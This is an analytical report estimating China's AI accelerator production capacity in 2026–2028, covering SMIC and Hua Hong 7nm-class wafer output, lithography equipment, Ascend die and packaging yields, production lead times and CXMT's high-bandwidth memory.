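In March 2026 SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7nm-class chips, according to Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Four people told Reuters that Hua Hong Group was preparing to become the second. Its contract manufacturing business, Huali, was readying a 7nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Two of them said Huali planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and expand later. That initial output would add perhaps a tenth or less to SMIC's capacity by Patel and colleagues' figures, but a larger share by Nikkei Asia's.

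Hua Hong has not confirmed the plan, and when Reuters reported it, the company's website listed only 22nm and 28nm processes for Fab 6. Reuters could not establish how Hua Hong had developed the technology, how efficient the line was or which major toolmakers had helped. Three of its sources said Huawei was collaborating on the process. Another said SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei, had supported the research, and one person said the AI chip designer Biren was using the line for a prototype. Heise considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process, which fits Ahmad and Wagner's report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong. A transferred process would save years of development, but the company would still have to get it working on its own machines.

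Some of Hua Hong's publicly announced projects don't add advanced capacity. In July 2026, China's securities regulator approved the acquisition of Huali by the listed company Hua Hong Semiconductor. TrendForce describes the target as Fab 5, which makes 40nm to 55nm chips, according to Reuters. Hua Hong is also planning a line in Wuxi to process 55,000 wafers a month for specialty chips.

Huawei's own factories could eventually matter more. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They believe Huawei owns and runs several new factories linked to SiCarrier, and they cited reports that these factories together could outproduce SMIC in 2026. That is very unlikely for advanced chips, because Reuters described SMIC in March as China's only 7nm producer. Patel and colleagues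 also wrote that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips in September 2025.

Nikkei Asia gives more detail on three plants, all from unnamed sources:

- PengXinWei is a research base where Huawei develops chips and runs pilot production lines.
- Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, founded in late 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan, aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm.
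- JHICC, a former memory maker on a US blacklist, lets Chinese companies try out new tools and materials on a working production line.

None of these descriptions includes a figure for advanced wafer output. Huawei's spending on tools is good evidence that it is building large factories, but a factory can have the right machines for years before it produces many good chips. Until someone identifies a commercial chip from one of these plants, it makes sense to exclude them from current capacity and treat them as a reason the total could grow faster after 2027.

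### Machines, parts and servicing

In September 2025, ASML could still legally sell the NXT:1980, a machine that can print 7nm-class chips, to customers in China, including some SMIC facilities, according to Patel and colleagues. The number of machines on SMIC's advanced lines is not public. ASML told Reuters that it does not comment on deliveries, and its total sales to China would not show how many machines are on those lines, because factories making older chips and memory buy the same ones.

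A rough calculation shows what the targets would require. Suppose one machine completes 100,000 exposures a month and a 7nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures:

*wafers per machine per month = 100,000 ÷ 40 = 2,500*

China would then need 32 more machines to go from 20,000 wafers to 100,000, and 200 more to add another 500,000. ASML takes about a year and a half to make 200 machines for all its customers. If a finer process needed 60 exposures per wafer, China would need 50% more machines. These inputs are round assumptions, but they suggest that China could reach the 100,000 goal with machines it has stockpiled or moved from older lines, while the 2030 target would require large deliveries for several years.

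A chip line also needs more than lithography machines. Multipatterning requires a great deal of equipment for depositing and etching films, most of which comes from American, Japanese and Chinese companies. Patel and colleagues think that, besides the tools Chinese factories stockpiled ahead of export controls, China may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported chipmaking equipment, possibly enough to equip Huawei's factories too. Restricted tools can also reach China through third countries, because Japan and the Netherlands have no equivalent of the American rules on re-exports.

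In November 2026 SMIC said that suppliers needed more than 24 months to deliver some of its equipment (Che and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). If SMIC ordered such equipment at the end of 2026, it would arrive at the end of 2028 at the earliest. SMIC expected the delays to affect its capital spending in 2026, which fell from $1.84 billion in the second quarter to $1.09 billion in the third. Much of its growth in 2027 therefore depends on equipment that it has already bought or ordered.

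SMIC also needs foreign parts and engineers to keep its existing machines running. Its interim report includes a routine warning that few companies in the world can supply some of the parts, software, core equipment and servicing it uses. A ban on new machines would stop SMIC from expanding, whereas an effective ban on parts and servicing would gradually reduce the capacity it already has. Patel and colleagues point out that under existing controls, non-American suppliers such as VAT Group, a Swiss maker of vacuum valves, could still ship critical components to China.

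Chinese toolmakers can replace some of this equipment. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei Asia that they had made meaningful progress in everything except lithography. Even in lithography, Shanghai Micro Electronics makes "dry" DUV machines, which do not use immersion. In Ma's article, the company says that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers and are available over 92% of the time. Dry machines can't print the finest layers of an advanced chip, but using them for coarser layers frees time on ASML immersion machines.

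Chinese immersion machines would help more directly. If the 20 that Aishengna plans for 2027 worked at half the speed assumed above, they would support about 25,000 7nm-class wafers a month. But all 20 would have to go to advanced lines and align patterns accurately enough for multipatterning, and some are meant for CXMT. They will probably contribute far less in 2027.

### Who gets the wafers

Chinese central and local governments help decide which chip designers get advanced capacity. Nikkei Asia's sources put Huawei first in line, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the server maker Sugon, then smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Many of these companies used to rely on TSMC or Samsung but have since turned to SMIC.

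SMIC has little spare capacity to offer chip designers. Its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, above its target of roughly 95%, which leaves the rest for research. The 97.3% figure covers all its processes, but the shortage is clearest for advanced chips. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argued in July that SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity was a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips. Donnie Teng, an analyst at Nomura, told Nikkei Asia that the designers' prospects depend on whether they can get advanced chips made in China.

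Phone processors compete with AI chips for the same wafers. In September 2025 SMIC was giving Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity. Patel and colleagues explained that phone processors made better business sense because they are smaller, and SMIC's yields on large dies were poor. Their baseline forecast gives Ascend at most 20,000 wafers a month. That would be a third of the capacity they expect for 2026. But if Nikkei Asia's estimate is right, it would use all the capacity SMIC had at the start of the year, leaving none for Cambricon and the other designers.

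Huawei could make more AI chips by making fewer phones. China would not run out of smartphones, because TSMC still makes processors for Xiaomi and Oppo. SMIC's revenue from phone chips of all kinds fell about 10% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly $440 million, but 付 and 王 describe freed capacity going to memory and power chips. Older lines for such chips can't necessarily make AI chips, so a weak phone market does not automatically mean more wafers for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

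Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used TSMC to make its data-centre processors and, through shell companies, the switch chips that connect its accelerators. If Huawei lost that access, SMIC would have to make these chips too, leaving fewer wafers for accelerators. An estimate of domestic-only output that counts only Ascend dies would leave out the wafers these other chips need.

The wafer shortage is consistent with Patel and colleagues' view that memory limits Huawei's output first. Liang and Li were comparing manufacturing capacity with design ability. Huawei gets the most wafers and can run out of memory while it still has spare processor dies, whereas a smaller designer may have a finished design and a memory supplier but no production capacity at SMIC. Zhao expects the industry's severe capacity shortage to last until the middle or second half of 2028 and thinks computing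 chips may remain scarce after that.

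## From wafer to finished processor: yield, packaging and time

At a plausible yield, Huawei could make 1.5 million of its newest accelerators a year from about 6,250 wafers a month. That is less than a third of the lowest estimate of China's capacity for 7nm-class wafers, so wafer supply probably doesn't limit Huawei at that volume. The number of wafers needed depends on how many dies on each wafer work and how many packages pass their final test. The time each chip takes to finish also matters, because it determines which year's wafers count toward a given year's output.

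### Good dies from a wafer

A round wafer always has some incomplete dies around its edge. A common approximation divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts an allowance for them:

*dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. For the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² die, the first term is about 106 and the second about 26, which leaves 80. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank study from March 2025, also gives roughly 80. For the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die, the formula gives 143 dies per wafer.

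Some of these dies will have a defect. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is:

*Y = exp(−A × D)*

D is the average number of defects per unit area. Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a yield of 50% would fall to 25%.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm², by assuming that 70% of these chips work. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the real figure, but 70% gives a usable starting point:

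*D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²*

With the same defect density, larger dies do much worse:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Hypothetical large die | 800 | 64 | 12% | 8 |

Each Ascend needs two dies, so before packaging losses a wafer provides enough for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. A 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies still provides more than twice as much total computing power as a wafer of 910C dies.

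The last row of the table shows why Huawei would rather join two 400 mm² dies than make one of 800 mm². A defect in one half of a large die ruins the other half too. The factory can test the smaller dies separately and pair only those that work, which gives 25 pairs per wafer instead of eight large dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

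Stacking dies can remove this advantage. A factory that bonds two whole wafers face to face can't choose which dies meet, so a good die may be bonded to a bad one. Epoch AI calculates that, before any bonding failures, about half of two-layer stacks of Kirin-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. This difference helps explain why Huawei is stacking phone chips several years before Ascends.

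### How many wafers 1.5 million accelerators need

Suppose Huawei wants 1.5 million finished Ascend 950s in a year and 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes. It has to start 1.875 million packages, which contain 3.75 million good dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that takes 75,000 wafers a year, or 6,250 a month.

Estimates of China's 7nm-class capacity in 2026 range from about 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, so these accelerators would use 10% to 31% of it. If Ascend received 20,000 wafers a month, the maximum in Patel and colleagues' baseline, Huawei could make 4.8 million 950s a year.

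Huawei's actual needs in 2026 are probably smaller still. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million units includes 430,000 910Cs, for which Huawei probably has many dies left over from 2025. The other 1.07 million are 950s, which would need about 4,500 wafers a month.

Patel and colleagues also concluded in 2025 that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production, although one of their supporting figures can't be right. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but only 1.6 million 910C dies would fit on those wafers, even without defects. At an 18% yield, about 280,000 dies a month would be good, or 3.4 million a year. The figure therefore makes sense as a yearly total, and their conclusion still holds.

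JP Morgan was more pessimistic. In a 2025 forecast reported in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, it expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 dies from Chinese factories in 2026, counted as if each measured 700 mm². That is as much silicon as about 1.4 million Ascend 950 dies, which would make fewer than 600,000 finished units after packaging losses. Under this forecast, Huawei could run short of processor dies before memory. But at the defect density used above, making these dies would take only about 5,600 wafers a month, so JP Morgan must have expected SMIC to give Ascend a small share of its capacity, or to have even worse yields.

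### What outsiders have reported about Ascend yields

Published yields for Huawei's 910-series chips range from 20% to 50%. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) says that Reuters' sources put the 910C's yield at 20% in November 2024, and also mentions a reported 50% for the older 910B. A 910C contains two 910B dies, so these figures can't both be yields for the same die counted in the same way.

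In February 2025, the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40% for the 910C and a goal of 60% (Tsai and Li, *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*). A few weeks later, CSIS's industry sources disputed this and said the yield was still 20%. Mizuho put SMIC's Ascend yield at about 30% in 2025 (Saleem, *Mizuho*), and Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's AI chips to reach 30% by the end of that year (Wccftech, *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*). Cambricon's 590 and 690 accelerators reportedly also had a yield of 20% (Tom's Hardware), so low yields are not specific to Huawei's designs.

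Morgan Stanley's estimate is also consistent with the 2 million good dies a year that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make for the 910C. The bank expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, which would give that many good dies at 80 dies per wafer and a 30% yield.

To apply these estimates to the Ascend 950, the yields have to be adjusted for its smaller die:

| Yield of a 665 mm² die | Basis | Same defect density on a 400 mm² die | Wafers a month for 1.5 million 950s |
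|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Worked example | 35% | 6,250 |
| 20% | CSIS, March 2025 | 38% | 5,800 |
| 30% | Mizuho and Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 48% | 4,500 |
| 40% | Financial Times, February 2025 | 58% | 3,800 |
| 60% | Goal reported in February 2025 | 74% | 3,000 |

Tripling the yield of the large die only halves the number of wafers Huawei needs, because smaller dies lose less yield to a high defect density.

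### Perfect dies and usable dies

The reported yields of 20% and 40% may describe the same wafers. An AI processor contains many copies of the same core, so its maker can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a slower model. CSIS's source counted about 16 fully working dies out of 80 and said an unknown number of others worked at reduced performance. CSIS suspects the Financial Times' sources included both groups in their 40% figure.

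The yield formula makes this explanation plausible. If 20% of dies are perfect, the average die has 1.6 defects and about 32% of dies have exactly one. If half of those have the defect in a core that Huawei can switch off, another 16% of dies become usable, for a total of 36%. The same assumption would raise the Ascend 950's yield in the worked example from 35% to 54% and lower its wafer requirement to about 4,100 a month.

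Sources disagree about how many imperfect dies Huawei sells. CSIS reports little demand for them, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* states that most 910Bs and 910Cs ship with some computing elements disabled. The second account fits better with the fact that demand for Huawei's chips exceeds supply.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* also argues that the total yield can't be as low as 20%, because production at that yield would make no financial sense. This argument is weak because Huawei has few other ways to get processors. Tsai and Li report that the Ascend line first became profitable when the yield reached 40%, which means that Huawei had been making the chips at a loss before then.

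### Does the formula hold?

Data from TSMC fit the formula well. CSIS gives a yield of 41.5% for Nvidia's move to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020 and more than 90% for Apple's A12 phone processor from roughly the same period. Nvidia's chip that year, the A100, measured 826 mm², so a 41.5% yield implies 0.11 defects per cm², less than half the density in the worked example. At that density, the formula predicts a yield of about 92% for the 83 mm² A12. But the 41.5% figure is so precise that it may itself come from a similar formula, in which case the match would be weak evidence for the formula.

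Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a badly processed patch can ruin several neighbouring dies. Clustering leaves more dies elsewhere untouched, which helps large dies most. Engineers often account for it with a different formula:

*Y = (1 + A × D ÷ k)^(−k)*

A smaller k means stronger clustering. If k is 2 and the Kirin 9020 still yields 70%, the estimated yield rises from 35% to 41% for the Ascend 950 and from 18% to 26% for the 910C die. Assuming clustered defects also makes CSIS's figures more consistent with each other. CSIS puts the yield of SMIC's phone processors at 50–70%. A 20% yield on the Ascend die would imply 72% for the Kirin 9020 if defects were random, just outside that range, and 64% if they were clustered.

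The weakest assumption is that the Ascend 950 has the same defect density as the Kirin 9020. SMIC makes the Kirin on N+2, and all the Ascend yields in the table are for the 910 series. The 950 uses N+3, which needs more multipatterning, and Ahmad and Wagner consider N+3 less mature than TSMC's N6. If N+3 phone chips yielded only 50%, the bottom of CSIS's range for SMIC's phone processors, the Ascend 950 would yield 13%. Huawei would then need about 16,500 wafers a month for its 1.5 million accelerators, most of the 20,000 in the lowest capacity estimate. It would need more than 20,000 if the yield fell below about 11%.

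TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeats an industry claim that SMIC's 5nm yield was only a third of TSMC's. The claim deserves little weight because it also wrongly described Huawei as using that process for the 910C.

There are also reasons to expect better yields from N+3 than in the pessimistic case. SMIC started with a small die, the roughly 140 mm² Kirin 9030, which let its engineers find problems before they made a die almost three times as large. It did the same with N+2, making the 107 mm² Kirin 9000S before the much larger Ascend die, according to 3DTested. CSIS blamed SMIC's low yields partly on a shortage of inspection and measuring tools, and its sources said SMIC had bought unused American equipment from other Chinese factories in a deal completed in early 2025. CSIS expected yields to rise well above 20% as a result, though not to TSMC's best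 level.

If yields are close to those reported, Huawei has enough wafers for 1.5 million accelerators. The capacity estimates combine N+2 and N+3, so how SMIC divides its lines between them is uncertain. The Ascend 950 could run short of N+3 wafers even if China had plenty of 7nm-class wafers overall. Wafers could also become the limit if Huawei redesigned its chips to use more processor silicon per gigabyte of memory, a possibility that Epoch AI raises.

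### Advanced packaging

Ordinary packaging puts one die on a base and connects it to a circuit board. Advanced packaging joins several dies so closely that they can exchange data almost as if they were one. The packager attaches an accelerator's dies and HBM stacks to the interposer with thousands of tiny solder bumps and fills the gaps with resin. These materials expand by different amounts when heated, so the package can warp and some bumps may fail to connect.

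CSIS's industry sources said in March 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies. That is enough for 1 million 910Cs, but a 75% packaging yield would leave 750,000.

Packaging losses grow with the number of parts in a package. A 910C has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If every part had the same chance of being connected successfully, a 75% package yield would imply a success rate of about 97.2% per part. At that rate, a 950DT with two dies and four stacks would yield 84%, and a future package with four dies and eight stacks would yield 71%. Larger packages also warp more easily, and each failure destroys more good silicon.

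Huawei's plan to put more or larger dies in each Ascend 970 would therefore increase these losses. TSMC is also making packages bigger, so Nvidia can do the same with denser dies. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

As long as memory is the scarcest part, Huawei gains more from better packaging than from better dies. Raising the packaging yield from 75% to 90% would give it 20% more finished accelerators from the same memory.

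China is stronger in packaging than in making wafers. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for the world's chip companies for decades, and Asia Times describes packaging and testing as relatively immune to American restrictions. It is unclear how much of Huawei's packaging each of them does. 3DTested could not establish whether SMIC has its own advanced packaging line or sends its dies to a company such as JCET. JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack CXMT's memory, according to Patel and colleagues, so they may have to expand two kinds of production at once.

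China's packaging capacity is harder to judge than its packaging skill, because public estimates of Huawei's output mostly concern wafers and memory. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the limit through 2028 and notes that its figures would be upper bounds if packaging ran short first. To produce 1.5 million working units a year at an 80% yield, China's packaging lines would have to start about 156,000 packages a month. If each package needed a 1,600 mm² interposer, about 27 interposers would fit on a wafer, and Huawei would need roughly 5,800 interposer wafers a month. That is close to the number of processor wafers, but older factories can make interposers because they have only coarse wiring and no transistors. The 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's 2026 units, should also be easier to package, because its memory appears to be too far from the processor for HBM connections.

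Foreign toolmakers can still sell China much of the equipment for the next step, hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder. Epoch AI lists wafer bonders, alignment tools and die bonders as free of export controls, while some of the tools that cut and fill vertical connections through silicon are restricted. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei's current Ascend chips don't need hybrid bonding, so these purchases are better evidence about its plans for stacked chips, and about memory, than about its present output.

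### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

JP Morgan estimated in 2025 that SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer of 910C dies, and that packaging and module assembly take another two months. The comparable total at TSMC is about four or five months, because wafer processing takes 90 to 100 days, according to 3DTested, and advanced packaging adds 30 to 60 days. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* overstates the gap by comparing the full eight months with about three at TSMC, which covers only the wafer.

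Most of the difference arises while the wafer is still in the factory. Multipatterning is an obvious cause, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, since TSMC's first 7nm process also used only DUV machines and was still much faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines, or slower tools and less automation in general. If wafers spend much of the six months waiting for a machine, more equipment would shorten the wait. N+3 could take longer than JP Morgan's estimate, since it needs more patterning steps than the process used for the 910C.

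A long production time doesn't reduce output once a factory runs at a steady rate, but it does delay the gains from expansion. Suppose SMIC has been starting 5,000 Ascend wafers a month and raises this evenly to 10,000 over one year. It starts 90,000 wafers that year, 50% more than the year before. If production takes eight months, however, only about 63,000 wafers become finished accelerators that year, an increase of 6%. If it takes four and a half months, about 72,000 do, an increase of 20%.

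Because a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished accelerator, the accelerators that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. Their number depends on SMIC's capacity during those months, so the low estimates for the start of 2026 are more relevant than forecasts for the end of the year. The delay would also explain why Epoch AI dates mass production of the 950PR to the first quarter of 2026, while Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments only in the second half, since a wafer started in January would become a finished accelerator in September.

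Memory also adds a delay. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend, and that CXMT reaches the HBM capacity forecast for a given year only at the end of that year. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Slow production also makes it harder to raise yields. Engineers can inspect a wafer along the way, but they don't learn how many dies work until it is finished. At six months per wafer, SMIC can make changes and see the full results about six times in three years, while TSMC could do so eleven or twelve times. SMIC can make up some of the difference by testing several changes in parallel, but not when one improvement depends on the result of another.

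If SMIC shortened the process from eight months to five, Huawei would receive a one-time gain of three months' worth of accelerators as the backlog of unfinished wafers shrank. Output would then return to the rate at which SMIC starts wafers. If the process still took eight months, a new production line would have to start wafers by about the 28th month of a three-year pause to add any finished Ascend chips before the pause ended.

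## High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and other Chinese makers

At CXMT's likely yields in late 2026, one of its memory wafers holds enough HBM for about four Ascend 950DTs, while one SMIC wafer holds enough processor dies for about 25. Huawei therefore needs roughly six memory wafers for every processor wafer. CXMT has only begun to make HBM, so memory will probably remain scarcer than processors until 2028.

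### How a memory stack is made

HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Zakaria (2025) goes through the manufacturing steps in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*:

1. The factory makes a wafer of memory dies. Each die stores data as electric charge in billions of capacitors, which sit in holes 40 to 60 times as deep as they are wide.
2. The factory etches holes 3 to 5 micrometres across into the dies and fills them with metal. These "through-silicon vias" will carry data and power between the layers of the stack.
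3. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper.
4. A packaging line tests the dies, cuts them apart and bonds the good ones on top of one another. An "8-high" stack has eight memory dies, and newer stacks have 12 or 16.
5. The stack sits on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor.

Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, with a film between the layers. SK Hynix, the market leader, heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with resin, which is faster and carries heat away better. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method. Perfecting it could take years, because SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese supplier that helped develop its resin. CXMT would have to work out its own recipe with another company.

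Some memory is lost at each stage, and the losses multiply. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis study, assume that 35% of CXMT's dies for 8-high HBM3 pass their first test and that 70% of the stacks made from those dies work:

*overall yield = 0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25*

If 80% of finished accelerators then pass their own test, only a fifth of the wafer's memory dies end up in a working product.

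The first test, before stacking, makes HBM possible at these yields. If CXMT stacked untested dies, only about one stack in 4,400 would have eight good ones. Testing can't prevent damage during bonding, though, and taller stacks have more chances to fail. A 70% success rate for eight dies implies 95.6% per die, so a 12-high stack would succeed 59% of the time and the overall yield would fall to about 20%. Wang and colleagues also expect a lower yield for 12-high stacks, because the dies are harder to stack and bond.

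The 35% figure is surprisingly low for a company that makes ordinary DRAM in large quantities. Mature factories get yields of 85–90% from the same generation of DRAM, though Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT is still below that even for ordinary memory. HBM dies are also larger and must meet stricter performance requirements, so many of the rejected dies may store data correctly but run too slowly or too hot for a stack.

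### Which tools China can still buy

In December 2024, BIS, the US export-control office, restricted HBM and certain etching, deposition, lithography and inspection tools. The controls are tightest on the tools that make memory wafers and loosest on those that turn the wafers into stacks. The table combines details from Epoch AI, Zakaria, and Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

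| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Can China buy the tools? | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing memory cells | ASML | Older immersion DUV machines only | Immersion machines under test |
| Etching vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | From Tokyo Electron, not Lam | AMEC, Naura |
| Filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | No | Some deposition tools |
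| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Mostly | Not identified |
| Cutting out dies | DISCO, Panasonic | Yes | Not identified |
| Bonding dies | Besi, EV Group, Hanmi | Yes | Naura |

Etching the vertical holes in HBM no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. AMEC advertises a tool that etches holes as narrow as 1 micrometre, narrower than current HBM needs, and Zakaria concludes that China can make this equipment itself. But advertised specifications may overstate a tool's speed or reliability, and Chinese suppliers still meet only about 15% of the country's advanced etching needs.

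Lithography sets a firmer but more distant limit. CXMT makes a generation of DRAM called 1z. Micron made the next two generations with DUV machines, and Zakaria expects CXMT to be able to do the same. That would be enough for the memory dies in HBM4, though probably not for those in its successor, HBM4E.

The base die could cause trouble earlier. SK Hynix and Samsung use advanced processor technology for their HBM4 base dies. CXMT could instead use a 12nm base die or one made on a memory process, which Zakaria estimates would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. Huawei's roadmap doesn't require more than this for now. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, needs memory between HBM3E and HBM4.

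It is less certain how long CXMT can keep adding equipment. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that its stockpile of tools would last through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to expand HBM production or move to newer generations. American suppliers began withdrawing staff from CXMT's factories in February 2025, according to TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025). But the US left CXMT off its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China.

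Companies can also go further than the law requires. *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (TrendForce, May 2025) relayed a report that Hanmi, a South Korean firm, had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping bonding machines for HBM. No export control required it to stop. If Hanmi did stop, CXMT would have to rely more on other foreign suppliers or on Chinese machines.

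### What CXMT had in production by the end of 2026

CXMT's HBM3 is behind schedule. In October 2025 the company had reportedly given samples to Huawei and planned mass production for 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. By January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed delays to technical problems and to pressure to use Chinese suppliers. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, gave the new date as the second half of the year. In June, Wang and colleagues believed CXMT was still struggling to produce a stable supply of 8-high HBM3 and might skip that generation.

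CXMT's HBM3E has moved faster. In June 2025 the company was aiming to launch it in 2027, according to Liang and Li's *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap*. By September 2026 it had started "risk production", making early batches before it had finished qualifying the product. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory and could use it commercially in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

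Reuters gave the first yield figures on 28 October. Two people told the news agency that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). One of them expected limited production to begin within two months, or by late December. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT has sent customers an updated design meant to raise the yield.

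It isn't clear which yield Reuters' sources meant. If 20–30% is the share of dies that end up in working stacks, it matches the 25% that Wang and colleagues had assumed for HBM3 four months earlier. If it is only the share of dies that pass their first test, and 70% of stacks then work, the overall yield is 14% to 21%. The first reading is more likely, because SK Hynix's 70% would be a poor yield for a mature factory's dies alone.

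Sources disagree on whether any Chinese maker had begun producing HBM in volume. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that none had. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get enough HBM from CXMT and XMC in 2026 for 240,000 accelerators. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as "volume". A line that starts 5,000 wafers a month at a 25% yield makes about 82,000 stacks, enough for some 16,000 finished 950DTs. That output is large for a trial but very small by SK Hynix's standards.

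### The forecast for CXMT's HBM wafers

Epoch AI's projections of Chinese HBM rest on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT sets aside for it. Wang and colleagues published the same path in June 2026, together with their forecast of the company's total capacity:

| End of year | CXMT's total wafers a month | Wafers a month for HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
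| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT doesn't publish these allocations. Wang and colleagues inferred the low starting point partly from company filings, in which ordinary memory accounted for about 99% of revenue in 2025. For the later figures they relied more on judgment, assuming that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it would choose to.

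Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) estimates that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice the SemiAnalysis figure, with mass production by the end of 2026. The delays to HBM3 make this estimate hard to believe.

The autumn reports fit the yield that SemiAnalysis assumed, but they don't fit its forecast of wafer starts well. To meet that forecast, CXMT would have to be starting almost 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Companies rarely start that many wafers for a product that is only about to enter "limited production". The forecast could still be right if most of the wafers are for HBM3 or a custom product for Huawei, which Reuters' yield figures don't cover. But a delay of about six months seems more likely.

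CXMT could still reach the 2028 figure after a late start. It already has the wafer capacity, and converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM requires far less equipment than building a new one. Even if its tool stockpile ran out in 2027 and total capacity stopped at 420,000 wafers, 100,000 for HBM would be 24% of the total, up from 20%. Whether CXMT reaches the figure depends more on its yields and on what it and the government decide to make.

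### From a memory wafer to an accelerator

The wafer forecast can be converted into accelerators with five assumptions:

- A memory die measures about 11 by 11 mm, the usual footprint of an HBM3 stack. By the same formula as for processors, a 300 mm wafer then holds 524 dies.
- Each stack has eight dies of 3 GB each, or 24 GB in total.
- Each Ascend 950DT has four stacks. This is the 96 GB version, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026.
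- 80% of finished packages work.
- The yield is the share of memory dies on the wafer that end up in working stacks.

*950DTs per memory wafer = 524 × yield ÷ 8 ÷ 4 × 0.80*

The last three columns show how many 950DTs CXMT could supply with memory if it held each forecast level for a year and all its HBM went into this chip.

| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Stacks per wafer | 950DTs per wafer | At 30,000 wafers a month | At 55,000 | At 100,000 |
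|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 131 | 16 | 3.3 | 1.2 million | 2.2 million | 3.9 million |
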